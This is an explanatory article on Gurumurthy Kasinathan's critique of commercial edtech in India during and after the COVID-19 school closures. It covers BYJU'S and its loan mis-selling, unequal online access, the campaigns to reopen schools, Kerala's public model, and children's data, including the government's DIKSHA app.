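# Gurumurthy Kasinathan's critique of commercial edtech in India during and after COVID-19

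## Who is Gurumurthy Kasinathan, and what was the critique a response to?

Gurumurthy Kasinathan is an Indian educationist who co-founded and directs IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru. From 2020 he published a series of articles and reports criticising commercial edtech, a term for both digital technology used in education and the firms that sell it. India's schools shut in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and many did not reopen until September 2021. In those eighteen months, companies selling lessons through smartphone apps grew quickly, the largest being BYJU'S. Kasinathan argued that such firms deepened inequality between children, turned learning into a product, harvested children's data and weakened state-run schools. BYJU'S later collapsed, which renewed interest in his argument.

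### IT for Change and its work with teachers

Kasinathan spent much of his career outside education. According to Platform.coop, the website of a movement for cooperatively owned digital businesses, he worked for 15 years in the corporate sector, including at the financial software company i-flex solutions, and for five in government. His government work included time in the Policy Planning Unit of the school education department in Karnataka, the southern state whose capital is Bengaluru. The unit existed because of a World Bank programme, and Kasinathan later wrote a critical report on the Bank's private-sector arm. According to IT for Change's profile *Gurumurthy Kasinathan*, he also worked at the Azim Premji Foundation and held visiting posts at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences, where he taught courses on education leadership and on technology in education.

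IT for Change turned 25 in 2025. In education, it mostly trains teachers in government (state-run) schools and provides them with free and open-source software. The largest example is the Subject Teacher Forum, a programme with Karnataka's education department. According to Kasinathan and Sreemala (2025) in *Digital Technologies for Equitable Quality Education*, 20,000 government high school teachers in the programme learned to use free software to produce their own materials in mathematics, science, social science and languages. These materials were open educational resources, which anyone may copy, adapt and pass on. IT for Change has also helped translate the menus of free programs into Hindi and Kannada, the main language of Karnataka, and it trains teachers to use GeoGebra, a program that works as a graphing calculator.

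Kasinathan and IT for Change do not oppose computers in classrooms. IT for Change's list of his writings includes a 2024 proof of concept that uses machine learning to help government school pupils learn English. *EdTech for Equitable Education* (2025), the organisation's concept note for its October 2025 conference, named speakers from Khan Academy, ConveGenius and other edtech providers. Kasinathan moderated one of the conference's sessions with practitioners.

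Kasinathan's critique is about who owns the technology. *The Pandemic and the Platformization of Education* (Kasinathan, 2024) starts from two meanings of the word "free". A product may cost nothing, which he calls "gratis", or it may leave its users at liberty to study, change, copy and share it. The free software movement has used the word in the second sense since the 1980s. Most edtech apps are at best gratis. A school that owns a textbook can keep teaching from it, but the vendor of an app can withdraw it or change the terms, and the teacher has no recourse. Kasinathan argues that a teacher in that position can only consume the technology and has no say in how it fits the lesson.

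He then sorts edtech by who pays for it and who owns it:

- open technology that governments fund
- open technology that non-profit organisations fund
- open technology that companies fund, and for which they may charge a service fee
- proprietary technology, which the vendor owns and licenses out

The first three make up what he calls public edtech, because schools may own, study, change and share the result regardless of who paid for it. So a company can make money from education software that meets his definition. He also concedes that open software can be as useless or harmful in a classroom as proprietary software. Openness gives teachers room to find a good use for the software but doesn't guarantee that they will.

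This is a little hard to reconcile with his policy demands. IT for Change's *Platform Capitalism and Edtech*, which he wrote in January 2022, calls for a ban on all for-profit edtech. That ban would presumably cover a firm that sold support for open software, even though such a firm would pass the 2024 test. He may have had only firms like BYJU'S in mind, but the wording is general.

Kasinathan's concern about ownership predates the pandemic. In 2009, two years before BYJU'S existed, he published a policy brief comparing "outsourced" and "integrated" approaches to computers in schools. The problem he was worried about grew in 2020.

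### Government schools, private schools and coaching

India has about 1.5 million schools and 247 million primary and secondary pupils. Many expensive private schools there have "Public School" in their names, so state-run schools are better called government schools. Gupta (2026), in the commentary *The AI divide*, puts their share at nearly half of all pupils from pre-primary to higher secondary level. These pupils come largely from poor and low-income families with few alternatives, so a policy that harms government schools harms mainly the poor. Gupta also describes poor quality and weak accountability in the government system, which give families who can pay reasons to look elsewhere.

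Two pieces of law matter to the argument. The Right of Children to Free and Compulsory Education Act of 2009 gives every child from the age of six to 14 a right to free schooling. In its 1993 *Unni Krishnan* judgment, the Supreme Court held that bodies providing education may not operate for profit. In *The Edtech Leviathan*, Kasinathan and Dasarathy (2022) wrote that edtech firms that depend on investors' money violate the "spirit" of that judgment. The word "spirit" matters because an app that sells lessons to parents is not a school. In a 2024 newspaper column, *Byju's spectacular meltdown*, Datta describes the odd result of a for-profit industry serving a non-profit sector.

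Paid teaching outside school existed before edtech, though. When the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank arm that invests in private companies, explained why it was buying a stake in BYJU'S, it noted that Indian pupils typically attend several private tutoring classes a week, or even a day, after school (IFC, 2016). According to Datta, families pay for tutoring because colleges have too few places, above all in engineering and medicine, and the entrance examinations are fiercely competitive. Many children also leave ordinary classrooms with very weak reading and arithmetic, and lower-income families pay because they see education as the only honest way to get ahead.

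The best-known centre of this coaching industry is Kota, a city in Rajasthan where many businesses prepare students for entrance examinations. Kota is notorious for suicides among these students, which Kasinathan attributes to extreme pressure from the coaching businesses and from parents. He and Dasarathy argue that an app could spread the same pressure across the country. A Kota coaching business has a limited number of seats, charges a lot and takes mainly students who are preparing for a particular examination. An app has no such limits and can be sold to the parents of any child in any grade.

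### Eighteen months without school

School closures began in March 2020. Murali and Maiorano (2021) trace the uneven reopening that followed in *Education during the COVID-19 Pandemic in India*. The national government allowed schools to reopen from 15 October 2020 but left the timing to the states. Himachal Pradesh, Andhra Pradesh and Uttarakhand opened theirs, then had to shut them again when teachers and pupils caught the virus. In February 2021 a larger group of states, including Karnataka, planned to bring back pupils, mainly those in grades 9 to 12, who had board examinations ahead. A second wave of infections arrived in March, and a dozen states decided to keep their primary schools closed. Schools across much of the country did not begin to open until the start of September 2021, with half-full classrooms and temperature checks at the door.

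As of mid-September 2021, UNESCO had counted 69 weeks of school closures in India, more than in any other country. *Digital Dollar?* (Kasinathan and Ganapathy, 2022) cites a later statement in which the Indian government, relying on UNESCO, ranked India second to Uganda.

A young child in a village could go from the spring of 2020 to the autumn of 2021 without entering a classroom. Teachers tried to fill the gap with television, radio, WhatsApp messages and video calls, but these reached some children far more than others. Kasinathan campaigned for schools to reopen. The closures also gave edtech companies an opportunity that marketing alone could not have created.

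### BYJU'S before its fall

Byju Raveendran's company BYJU'S, legally Think & Learn Private Limited, started in Bengaluru in 2011. By the time of the IFC's investment in 2016, it had about 800 employees and sold video-based mathematics and science lessons for grades 6 to 12, along with entrance exam preparation, all for use on a mobile phone. Users had downloaded its main product, The Learning App, more than 4.5 million times in under ten months, and over 43 per cent of paying users lived outside India's ten biggest cities. The IFC invested up to 15 million dollars, saying that BYJU'S would bring affordable, personalised teaching to places short of good teachers and replace rote learning with an understanding of concepts. Kasinathan, however, has since said that private products like Byju's can lead to rote, meaningless learning, with quality reserved for the affluent.

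BYJU'S was already large when the schools closed, and investors put much more money into the whole sector during the pandemic. Most of it was venture capital, which is high-risk investment in young firms made in the hope of very high returns, usually through fast growth. Kasinathan and Ganapathy report that edtech start-ups worldwide raised 16 billion dollars in venture capital in 2020, up from 7.1 billion the year before, and that Indian edtech alone raised 3.8 billion in 2021. They also cite a 30 per cent rise in the time Indians spent on education apps after the lockdown began. These figures cover the whole sector, in which BYJU'S was the largest firm.

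Datta estimates that BYJU'S spent at least 2.5 billion dollars on acquisitions and expansion. Kasinathan and Dasarathy counted nine acquisitions in its first ten years, and Kasinathan counted ten by late January 2022. One of them was WhiteHat Jr, which sold coding lessons for children as young as six. BYJU'S put its name on the shirts of the Indian men's cricket team and sponsored the Indian Premier League and the football World Cup. In June 2021 it announced a partnership with Google to supply schools with free lessons. At its height it had 60,000 employees, 75 times as many as in 2016.

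In March 2022 investors valued BYJU'S at 22 billion dollars, which made it the most highly valued edtech company in the world. Its accounts looked rather different:

| Year to March | Revenue (billion rupees) | Loss (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | 46 |
| 2022 | 53 | 82 |

Revenue more than doubled in a year, as one would expect with schools shut. But the company lost about two rupees for every rupee of revenue in the first year, and about one and a half in the second. The figures for 2022 came out only in November 2023, so investors agreed on the peak valuation without them. Datta records that the company lost 99 per cent of its value within two years of the peak.

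### The main texts

Kasinathan published the first four of the six texts below before BYJU'S peaked, so he could not have based them on its later fall. Three of the six have a co-author or are conversations with another person.

- In 2020 *The Hindu*, a national newspaper, ran a conversation between Kasinathan and V. Madhurima, who had helped to survey teachers about online classes. IT for Change's *What Challenges Do Online Classes Pose?* reproduces it. Kasinathan's main point is that online classes could serve only a small, well-off minority, and that if education is a right, then the state must provide the devices.
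- IT for Change's *Online Education Is Not the Solution* reprints his 2021 article for the *Deccan Herald*, a Bengaluru newspaper. He asks for a careful, gradual reopening of schools, and for public digital infrastructure that runs on free software.
- "The Edtech Leviathan", with Amshuman Dasarathy, appeared in the *Economic and Political Weekly* on 1 January 2022. It takes the Google partnership as its case and is the fullest early statement of the argument about platforms, meaning digital businesses that connect users with providers, collect data on both and can come to set the terms for both.
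- "Platform Capitalism and Edtech" followed in the same journal three weeks later. The education ministry had just advised parents to run their own background checks on edtech companies, and the companies were offering to write themselves a code of conduct. Kasinathan rejected both as useless and asked for the ban on for-profit edtech.
- "Digital Dollar?" (2022), with Anuradha Ganapathy, is a working paper for the charity Oxfam India. It examines the IFC's direct investments in five Indian edtech companies, BYJU'S among them, mostly from public documents and press reports. The two researchers sent questions to the IFC, BYJU'S and another of the firms, upGrad, in November 2021 and got no answers, though the IFC did later comment on the report.
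- "The Pandemic and the Platformization of Education" came out in the *Southern African Review of Education* in August 2024. It gathers the earlier arguments into one long paper and sets the state of Kerala, which has run its own school technology on free software since 2002, against the commercial model.

The newspaper pieces draw on what IT for Change saw while teaching in Bengaluru during the closures, and "Digital Dollar?" is an investigation supported by documents. The articles in the *Economic and Political Weekly* are mostly argument, much of it about what platforms would do to schools if nobody stopped them.

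In the 2025 article, written with editorial support from Susan Sreemala, Kasinathan extends the same argument to artificial intelligence. He proposes that no technology should come between teacher and learner, and that governments should require AI products for schools to pass tests as strict as those for new medicines. The article is the most recent of his edtech papers on IT for Change's *Education publications* page.

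## Why did Kasinathan say online learning could not replace closed schools?

In the summer of 2021, Karnataka's education department reported that 55 per cent of the state's pupils had internet access. Kasinathan thought that fewer than 25 per cent could follow lessons online. Much of his case against replacing school with online learning is about why those two figures differ.

### From 55 per cent to under 25

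The department surveyed pupils because the Karnataka High Court told it to. In June 2021, state officials had told the court that about 20 per cent of pupils lacked the technology for online classes. The survey covered 9.3 million pupils in classes 1 to 10 and found that about 40 per cent had no internet connection and 33 per cent had no phone, tablet or laptop, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka govt schools are set to start classes but 40% of students*. The Hindu's *Internet connectivity for students* adds that nearly 55 per cent had internet access and that there was no data on the other 5 per cent.

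Kasinathan disputed what people concluded from the count, not the count itself. In the 2021 article that IT for Change reprinted, he pointed out that the department records working toilets separately from toilets because many school toilets have no water. He wanted the same distinction for the internet, and defined pupils as having meaningful access only if they can use an online platform without interruption for a few hours a day.

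Many pupils with internet at home would fail that test. The phone usually belonged to a parent, and often both parents shared it. A parent who went out to work took the phone along, and in the evening siblings had to take turns. Most families bought mobile data in prepaid packs, which video lessons used up quickly, and a child whose pack ran out dropped out of the class. Villages could lose power for hours a day, so batteries went flat. Broken phones were hard to repair during lockdowns.

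IT for Change's *Notes from the Field* follows two girls at a government school in rural Mysuru district. In June 2021, just before their class 10 examinations, the school held online classes in English and mathematics, and 15 of the 53 pupils in one girl's class could attend. That girl had a phone but could not afford to top it up regularly because her mother was repaying loans. The English teacher paid for data personally and often ran out of it during lessons.

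Fifteen out of 53 is 28 per cent, close to Kasinathan's figure, but one class is weak evidence. He published no calculation for the 25 per cent, but cited IT for Change's teaching in Bengaluru South and research from across India. Bengaluru South had the highest reported access of any district in the state, at 74.64 per cent. The Annual Status of Education Report (ASER), a large household survey of rural children, provides a better check. According to The Hindu's *Big jump in number of rural students with a smartphone at home*, 71.6 per cent of rural pupils in Karnataka had a smartphone at home in 2021, and 35.6 per cent of those could use it at any time. Multiplying the two gives about 25 per cent.

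The match is partly luck. Unreliable mobile data and electricity would push the true share below 25 per cent, but a child who got the phone for three hours every evening might pass Kasinathan's test without having it "at all times". Still, he seems to have been roughly right about the size of the problem.

### Which children were cut off

In "Digital Dollar?", Kasinathan and Ganapathy used other researchers' surveys to show who these children were. For caste, income and region they relied on Reddy, Jose and Vaidehi (2021), who analysed a government household survey from 2017–18 in *Of Access and Inclusivity Digital Divide in Online Education*. "Essential digital infrastructure" in that analysis means a computer or tablet with internet access. A smartphone does not count, though the researchers also give figures for internet access on any device:

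| Students | Computer or tablet with internet (%) | Internet on any device (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Tribes (indigenous groups) | 4 | 13 |
| Scheduled Castes (Dalits) | 4 | 17 |
| Other Backward Classes (other disadvantaged castes) | 7 | 23 |
| Muslims | 8 | 23 |
| Everyone else | 21 | 45 |
| Poorest tenth | 2 | 10 |
| Richest tenth | 41 | 66 |
| Rural | 4 | 17 |
| Urban | 21 | 44 |
| All India | 9 | 25 |

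Kasinathan and Ganapathy quote only the computer and tablet figures from this analysis, which makes the exclusion of these groups look more complete than it was. The data also include college students and were more than two years old when schools closed. Phones were spreading quickly. *Digital Connectivity and Learning Losses during COVID-19* (Dasgupta, Parameswaran and Singh, 2026) puts the share of rural households with a smartphone at 36 per cent in 2018 and 75 per cent in 2022. But the same groups do badly in both columns, so the conclusion about inequality holds even when phones are included.

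The finding that only 26 per cent of girls had access to a phone comes from the Centre for Budget and Policy Studies' *Life in the time of Covid-19* (2020), a survey of 3,176 mostly marginalised households in Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Assam, Telangana and Delhi. "Digital Dollar?" omits the figure for boys, which was 37 per cent. All but 17 of the households owned a mobile phone, but only 30 per cent of the children with one at home could use it at any time. Girls also had less time to study because 71 per cent of them did housework or care work during the lockdown, compared with 38 per cent of boys.

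Vegas, Shah and Fowler (2021), in *Ed tech and educational opportunity during the COVID-19 school closures*, reported partly conflicting results from a smaller survey in Chennai, the capital of Tamil Nadu, based on phone interviews with 201 households about 271 children aged four to 11. As Kasinathan would expect, children from better-off homes and private schools had more devices. One child in five attended a school that offered no remote teaching, and where schools did offer it, only 57 per cent of children attended every class. But girls were more likely than boys to have a smartphone to learn on, and they studied slightly more often.

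The two samples are very different. Vegas and colleagues interviewed families in one big city who had used government early-childhood centres, and asked only about young children. The gender gap in access seems to vary a lot with place and perhaps with age, so the 26 per cent figure shouldn't be generalised to all Indian girls.

Access to smartphones has kept improving since. In rural Karnataka, 93 per cent of children had a smartphone at home by 2024 and 76 per cent could use one, according to The News Minute's *93% of Karnataka students have smartphone access at home, ASER report*. Kasinathan's argument would now be largely out of date if it had been only about missing phones.

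### Live classes for some, WhatsApp files for others

He also argues that a market gives children unequal schooling even when they all have phones. Companies sell costlier products to richer customers and cheaper ones to poorer customers, and "free" products often make their money from users' data. In his 2024 paper, he describes the result during the closures. Wealthy children had live virtual classrooms, good connections and parents who could help, while poor children got files over WhatsApp to copy into their notebooks, or videos to watch, which he calls "WhatsApp-the-files". Poor children seldom received material suited to their level, help in working through it or comments on their work, all of which he considers necessary for learning.

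Some evidence from Chennai supports this. Parents there said that teachers used WhatsApp in most cases at both government schools (75 per cent) and private schools (64 per cent). Teaching through computers, laptops or tablets was more common in private schools, at 29 per cent against 12. UNICEF's *Rapid Assessment of Learning During School Closures in the Context of COVID-19* (2021) describes a different split across six states. Private school pupils mostly used WhatsApp, private tuition and live video classes, while government school pupils mostly used textbooks, YouTube and home visits from teachers.

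Kasinathan blames this stratification on private provision, which is only partly fair. The WhatsApp files that poor children received often came from government teachers, not from companies selling a cheaper product. The Karnataka authorities had told these teachers to use WhatsApp, YouTube and a state television channel. The gap between government and private schools is much older than edtech, and the closures would have widened it even without BYJU'S. His point applies better to what families bought on top of school, such as tuition and paid apps.

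The Mysuru pupils asked teachers at three private schools for the links to their Zoom classes to get round the divide. Fifteen pupils attended and then taught the rest.

### Were remote lessons better than nothing?

One reply to Kasinathan is that a poor lesson was better than none while schools were shut. UNICEF's survey gives this some support, since pupils who seemed to be learning more were also more likely to have used tools such as video classes. In a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2022), the upper house of India's parliament, the government cited a survey in which 56 per cent of teachers thought online classes had increased pupils' participation, though 34 per cent of parents thought children learned less. Dasgupta and colleagues cite trials in several countries in which remote tutoring raised test scores by 0.12 to 0.35 standard deviations, a substantial gain. But tutoring involves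 a person teaching the child, which "WhatsApp-the-files" lacked.

In their own study of India, however, Dasgupta and colleagues found that children lost more learning in districts with better mobile connectivity. They used ASER's reading and arithmetic tests of about 2.2 million rural children between 2014 and 2024, and compared districts that had many mobile phone towers per person before the pandemic with districts that had few. The better-connected districts lost an extra 0.054 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.048 in reading, and the difference lasted until 2024. It was larger for girls, adolescents and pupils in government schools. Time-use data suggest that children in the better-connected districts spent more time on indoor entertainment.

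The effect is small, and districts with more towers differ in other ways, including wealth. The comparison also can't show how a child with a phone fared against a neighbour without one. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that access was the main problem, or that connecting every child would have solved it. It fits better with Kasinathan's view that learning needs a teacher and a classroom.

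Kasinathan wanted every child to have internet access, but not as a replacement for school. In the 2021 article he wrote that digital education "should not be summarily dismissed", because richer children were already using it. He proposed shared computers in schools, libraries and village council offices, and a government server running free video-conferencing software. The state would pay internet providers so that families could connect to that server without using their data.

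### The campaign to reopen schools

If most children could not learn online, they lost a month of education for every extra month schools stayed closed. Kasinathan therefore campaigned for schools to open, at first through joint statements with other educationists. IT for Change's *Schools Must Reopen in a Phased Manner*, from 2020, proposed having different classes attend on different days, even if each child came only twice a week, and letting local councils decide when to close a school after an infection. It also noted that children out of school miss the midday meal and are more likely to be put to work or married off.

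The demand became stronger in early 2021, when Karnataka had reopened the upper classes but not classes 1 to 5. IT for Change's *Open All Primary Schools Now to Avoid a Learning Crisis* called for primary schools to open "fully and immediately". It cited a new Azim Premji Foundation study in which 92 per cent of children had lost at least one language ability and 82 per cent at least one mathematical ability since the previous year. It added that COVID-19 affected young children least and that they were already mixing with their neighbours.

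Kasinathan then helped found the National Coalition on the Education Emergency, which brought together individuals and groups from across India. Its campaign was called "Open Schools Now". When several states shut schools again because of the Omicron variant, the coalition said that schools should be "the last to close and the first to open", according to Scroll.in's *Closing schools would ‘spell disaster for children’, says Right to Education group*. It proposed that urban schools run at half capacity once more than 5 per cent of COVID-19 tests in an area were positive, that small schools stay open throughout, and that parents be allowed to keep their children at home.

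Ibrahim and Sharma, though IT for Change staff, acknowledge in *The National Coalition on the Education Emergency* that the coalition had limited influence. Karnataka issued a shortened version of its guidelines for helping pupils catch up, but the coalition could not repeat that success in many other states. It also failed to form partnerships with associations of migrant labourers and street vendors, who had little time or money to spare.

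The case for closure was mainly about health. UNESCO and UNICEF wrote in their *India Case Study* (2021) that India's swift and strict restrictions may have saved lives, though they meant the lockdown as a whole, not school closures in particular. Children rarely fall seriously ill, but they can infect teachers and grandparents. Many families worried about health, which was by far the most common reason in UNICEF's survey for not wanting to return to school. The 2021 statement also came at an unlucky time, shortly before the second wave. The earlier plan for phased opening with local closures would have coped with that wave much better than a full and immediate opening. Health is a weaker reason for keeping small village schools shut during the long periods when cases were low.

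### Karnataka's 2024 examination results

Kasinathan argues that the damage lasted for years. In his 2024 paper, he notes that only about half of Karnataka's pupils passed that year's class 10 public examination, compared with the usual 90 per cent. He repeats the education minister's explanation that these pupils had missed the 2020–21 school year at a crucial stage.

The state supervised the 2024 examination more strictly, which could also explain the lower pass rate. If fewer pupils could copy, fewer would pass even if they knew as much as earlier year groups. Pupils who sat the examination in 2023 had lost the same year of school in 2020–21, when they were just one class ahead of the 2024 group. If about 90 per cent of them passed, as Kasinathan's comparison implies, lost schooling alone can hardly explain such a sudden drop.

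The closures may still have contributed, but nobody can tell how much from the pass rate. ASER's tests are better evidence of lasting harm because its staff test children at home, so stricter examination halls don't affect the scores.

### Kerala as the counter-example

Kasinathan cites Kerala to argue that the divide was avoidable. The state's school technology body, Kerala Infrastructure and Technology for Education (KITE), is part of the government school system and has teachers on its staff across the state. Soon after the lockdown began, it started broadcasting lessons on its own television channel under the name First Bell. It also helped teachers run online classes, identified families without devices and found donated ones for them. Private vendors supplied none of the software or content. Kasinathan acknowledges that online classes still missed children in remote hill areas and tribal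 settlements, and that they could not match classroom teaching.

He cites UNICEF's survey as evidence that this worked. Across the six states, more than two-thirds of parents thought their children had fallen behind. In Kerala, about 70 per cent thought their children were progressing at least as well as they would have in school, and more than 90 per cent said their children were in touch with teachers.

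These are parents' opinions, and nobody tested the children. UNICEF's researchers also did their phone interviews early, in August and September 2020, and schools in much of India stayed closed for another year. Parents may well have judged by whether their child looked busy and the teacher called, and KITE could achieve those things more easily than it could get children to learn.

Kerala also had a large head start. In 2017–18, according to Reddy and colleagues, 57 per cent of its students had internet access at home, against 15 per cent in Karnataka. By 2021, Gaon Connection reported, 97.5 per cent of children in ASER's Kerala sample had a smartphone at home, and about three-quarters of those children could use it at any time. KITE's donated devices may explain a little of that lead, but most of it existed before the pandemic.

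Kerala shows that a state can run remote teaching for most of its children without a commercial vendor. It is weaker evidence that public edtech teaches better than commercial edtech, because the other five states in UNICEF's survey also relied heavily on public television, textbooks and their own teachers. A fair test would compare Kerala with a state that had similar home internet access but hired a company like BYJU'S to run its remote teaching.

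## How, in this account, do edtech firms profit from learning and from children's data?

Kasinathan expects a company like BYJU'S to treat schools and families much as Uber treated drivers and passengers, using investors' money to win them over and then charging them more once they have few alternatives. Children's data also help the company sell courses and train its teaching software.

### From free lessons to higher prices

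He set out the mechanism in the article on platform capitalism that IT for Change reprints. It has five steps:

1. Venture capital investors put large sums into a young firm and expect it to grow fast.
2. The firm spends the money on free or underpriced services, which rivals without such backing can't match.
3. As users arrive, a network effect sets in: the service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.
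4. The firm buys potential competitors and keeps its technical standards closed, so that other companies' products won't work with its own.
5. With few rivals left, it raises prices and dictates terms to everyone who depends on it.

His examples are Uber and its Indian rival Ola. Both ran up huge losses on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers, and now charge passengers and drivers more.

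The network effect is the weakest step in the argument, because a child watching a recorded lesson on fractions gains nothing when a million others watch it, whereas an Uber passenger gains when more drivers join. In the 2024 paper, Kasinathan gives better reasons to expect a few large firms to dominate. Copying software and recorded lessons costs almost nothing, which favours firms that can sell the same thing many times. People get used to one interface and don't want to learn another. And a platform with thousands of live tutors can dictate terms to each of them.

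BYJU'S only partly fits the pricing steps. It offered free trials and programmes, but it also sold courses for tens of thousands of rupees while Vedantu and Unacademy were still competing with it. It could charge high prices without a monopoly if its salespeople could persuade parents to pay them.

### Vidyartha

Kasinathan and Dasarathy used Vidyartha, a company that BYJU'S bought, as their example. According to BW Disrupt's *BYJU’S Acquires Vidyartha, Aims to Strengthen Its Personalized Learning Offerings*, Vidyartha's founders said that it focused on "deep profiling students" to find gaps in their learning, which BYJU'S would then fill.

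In June 2021 Vidyartha became the platform for a partnership with Google. According to a BYJU'S press release (2021), the partnership offered schools, free of charge, slides, assignments and tests in mathematics and science, along with Google's classroom software and video calls for up to 100 people. Every teacher, pupil and administrator at a participating school would get an official email address run by Google, and the school could use the platform to track classroom learning.

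Kasinathan and Dasarathy saw the free product from BYJU'S and Google as predatory pricing. BYJU'S would reach pupils through their schools, and Google would get children used to its products, much as Microsoft had once done by offering free teacher training in its Office programs. A school that took its email, lessons and tests from the same partnership would find it hard to leave. Competition authorities might miss the danger because they usually look for high prices, and this product was free. Kasinathan and Dasarathy therefore wanted the law to separate the businesses that provide infrastructure, content and artificial intelligence, and to give schools and parents joint ownership of pupils' data.

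The press release supports their description of the offer. They also predicted what the two companies would do with their position, but this mostly didn't happen. It is unclear how many schools joined or when the service stopped, but BYJU'S collapsed before it could dominate schools and charge them more.

By May 2025 an insolvency professional was running Byju's, and its main app was no longer in Google's app store because of unpaid bills to Amazon, which hosted it, according to The Week's *Byju's Learning app delisted from Google Playstore due to non-payment to vendor* (2025). People who had already installed the app could no longer open the lessons they had paid for, as Outlook Business' *Byju’s Removes Flagship App from Google Play Store Over AWS Payment Issue* reports. Kasinathan had warned that a vendor can take its product away at any time, though in this case customers lost access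 because the vendor had run out of money.

Google still has ambitions in Indian schools. The Free Press Journal's *Google Partners With Governments, UNICEF For AI Education Push In India* (2026) describes an AI training series in six Indian languages for educators, with partners in Maharashtra, Assam, Chhattisgarh, Ladakh and Punjab.

### From free trial to loan

The evidence about how BYJU'S sold to families is much stronger. According to Kasinathan and Ganapathy, a family usually signs up for a 15-day free trial, and BYJU'S can see what the child does in the app. When the trial ends, a sales agent contacts the parents and urges them to buy a subscription lasting one to eight years. Some parents take a loan from an outside lender to pay for it.

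Rakesh Kumar, a carpenter near Delhi who earned about 20,000 rupees a month, met two BYJU'S salesmen in a park in September 2022. He told his story to the news service Context, whose investigation Frontline published. The salesmen came to his home, quizzed his 11-year-old daughter for two hours, called her academically weak and pressed him to buy a course for 36,000 rupees. He paid 7,000 rupees, believing he could get it back within the trial period. One of the salesmen used Kumar's phone and identity cards to take out a loan in Kumar's name. Kumar found out only when a finance company sent reminders about the instalments. He went to a BYJU'S centre a dozen times to cancel, but the payments continued.

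The business news site The Ken had earlier reviewed 110 complaints from consumer forums and social media. In 54 of them, the customer had not known that the subscription came with a loan. The average loan was around 66,000 rupees, or 44 per cent of India's annual income per head.

Because the sample consists of complaints, it doesn't show that half of BYJU'S customers, or even half of its borrowers, were deceived. It leaves out satisfied customers, but also dissatisfied ones who never complained, and poorer parents may not know where to complain. Kasinathan and Ganapathy acknowledge that the cases might look isolated for a company with 6.5 million paying subscribers, but they suspect that far more go unreported. Finding out how many would require asking a random selection of borrowers what they thought they were signing.

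BYJU'S denied mis-selling. It told Context that an internal team verified every sale, and that an audit requested by an investor and carried out by the consultancy Bain & Company found no mis-selling "at all". It said it sold more than 150,000 products a month and received about 1,500 refund requests, or 1 per cent. But several customers said BYJU'S had never registered their attempts to cancel, so that count might not include them.

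Context also interviewed 26 current and former salespeople, who described a culture that encouraged them to mislead clients. Most said they had weekly sales targets of at least 100,000 rupees. BYJU'S called them an "infinitesimal percentage" of its staff. They are a tiny share, but they worked inside the system, and their accounts match those of the 22 customers Context interviewed. This agreement makes it hard to blame a few rogue agents, though the interviews can't establish how often salespeople misled customers.

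In March 2023 The Morning Context reported that unpaid loans were building up among customers who had cancelled their courses. The Free Press Journal reports that the lender Aditya Birla Finance complained to the Mumbai police in July 2024, alleging that BYJU'S founders and directors had cheated it of about 250 million rupees through student loans.

### Data for selling and data for sorting

BYJU'S salespeople told Context they knew a child's name, age and grade and the family's phone model before they called. Parents said companies such as BYJU'S had collected contact details on forms that pupils filled in at school. The head of India's child rights commission accused BYJU'S of buying phone numbers. BYJU'S replied that it had never bought any database, according to Lokmat Times' *BYJU'S denies buying student databases after NCPCR allegation* (2022). It also told Context it kept no data without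 its users' permission.

Kasinathan objects that the users are children, who are too young to consent. He also claims that BYJU'S assembled a "360°" picture of households' finances and psychology. The interviews support a more modest claim, that salespeople knew enough to tailor a pitch.

Kasinathan also worries about software that uses children's data to make decisions about them. If past records show pupils from marginalised castes leaving school early more often, a program trained on those records will predict that similar pupils will also leave. It may then recommend vocational courses for them while keeping upper-caste pupils on the academic track. The pupils' later jobs and wages become new data that seem to confirm the prediction. Kasinathan and Dasarathy fear that schools would treat these predictions as scientific. They say a 2018 strategy by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy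 think tank, envisaged using AI to identify likely dropouts and recommend vocational education for them.

They also cite the United Kingdom, where an algorithm graded pupils in 2020 after examinations were cancelled because of the pandemic. It relied heavily on each school's past results, so it could mark down a strong pupil at a weak school. The government dropped it after protests. The case shows that the mechanism is real, though an examinations regulator designed the algorithm and no edtech firm was selling it.

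Kasinathan and his co-authors forecast that software will sort pupils by caste in India, but they don't identify an Indian school where this has happened. A school could also respond to a prediction that a child may drop out by giving that child more help. The harm depends on how the school uses the prediction, so a rule about its use would address the problem more directly than a rule about who owns the software.

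### DIKSHA, the government's own app

Kasinathan's 2024 paper cites a Human Rights Watch study as evidence that pandemic edtech endangered children's privacy. The study covered products that 49 governments had endorsed (Human Rights Watch, *Governments Harm Children's Rights in Online Learning*, 2022). It found that 145 of 163 products, or 89 per cent, put children's rights at risk or violated them (Counterview, *Surveillance?*, 2022).

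Human Rights Watch didn't examine BYJU'S, so its study is not evidence against that company. The study does include damaging findings about DIKSHA, the education ministry's own app for grades 1 to 12. Human Rights Watch (2022) said in a later letter that DIKSHA could collect a child's precise location and sent children's personal data to Google for advertising. Some state education ministries had set quotas for teachers to make their pupils download the app, so families could hardly refuse.

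DIKSHA left the personal data of nearly 600,000 pupils and more than a million teachers on the open web for more than a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Indian Government App Exposed Children's Personal Data* (2023). The data included children's names, schools and test scores. The ministry denied that the app collected precise locations or used data commercially, then announced an outside security audit and promised better privacy protection (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

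DIKSHA is a serious problem for the view that the danger lies in private ownership. The government owns the app and built it on open-source software, so it would seem to count as public edtech in Kasinathan's sense. But open code doesn't protect a badly secured server. He could reply that the advertising data went to Google, a private company, and that his 2024 paper also warns against centralised systems, whoever runs them. That warning fits DIKSHA well, since a system that kept records in each school or district would have had less to leak at once. But this reply makes control and security as important as ownership, which he usually puts first.

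### What the law now requires

India had no general data protection law when Kasinathan wrote his 2022 articles. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. Companies must get verifiable consent from a parent before using a child's data, and they may not track children, monitor their behaviour or target advertisements at them. Fines can reach 2 billion rupees. The government published the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies until May 2027 to meet the main duties.

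The rules exempt educational institutions from asking parents before monitoring pupils for teaching or safety. Government services for children have a similar exemption, which might cover DIKSHA. It is unclear whether a company that sells lessons through an app counts as an educational institution. If it does, the law may barely restrict the monitoring that personalised learning depends on.

Kasinathan and Dasarathy had argued against relying on individual consent at all. The BYJU'S cases give this some support, because a parent who can end up with a loan by mistake can also agree to data collection by mistake.

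### Does personalised learning reduce education to units?

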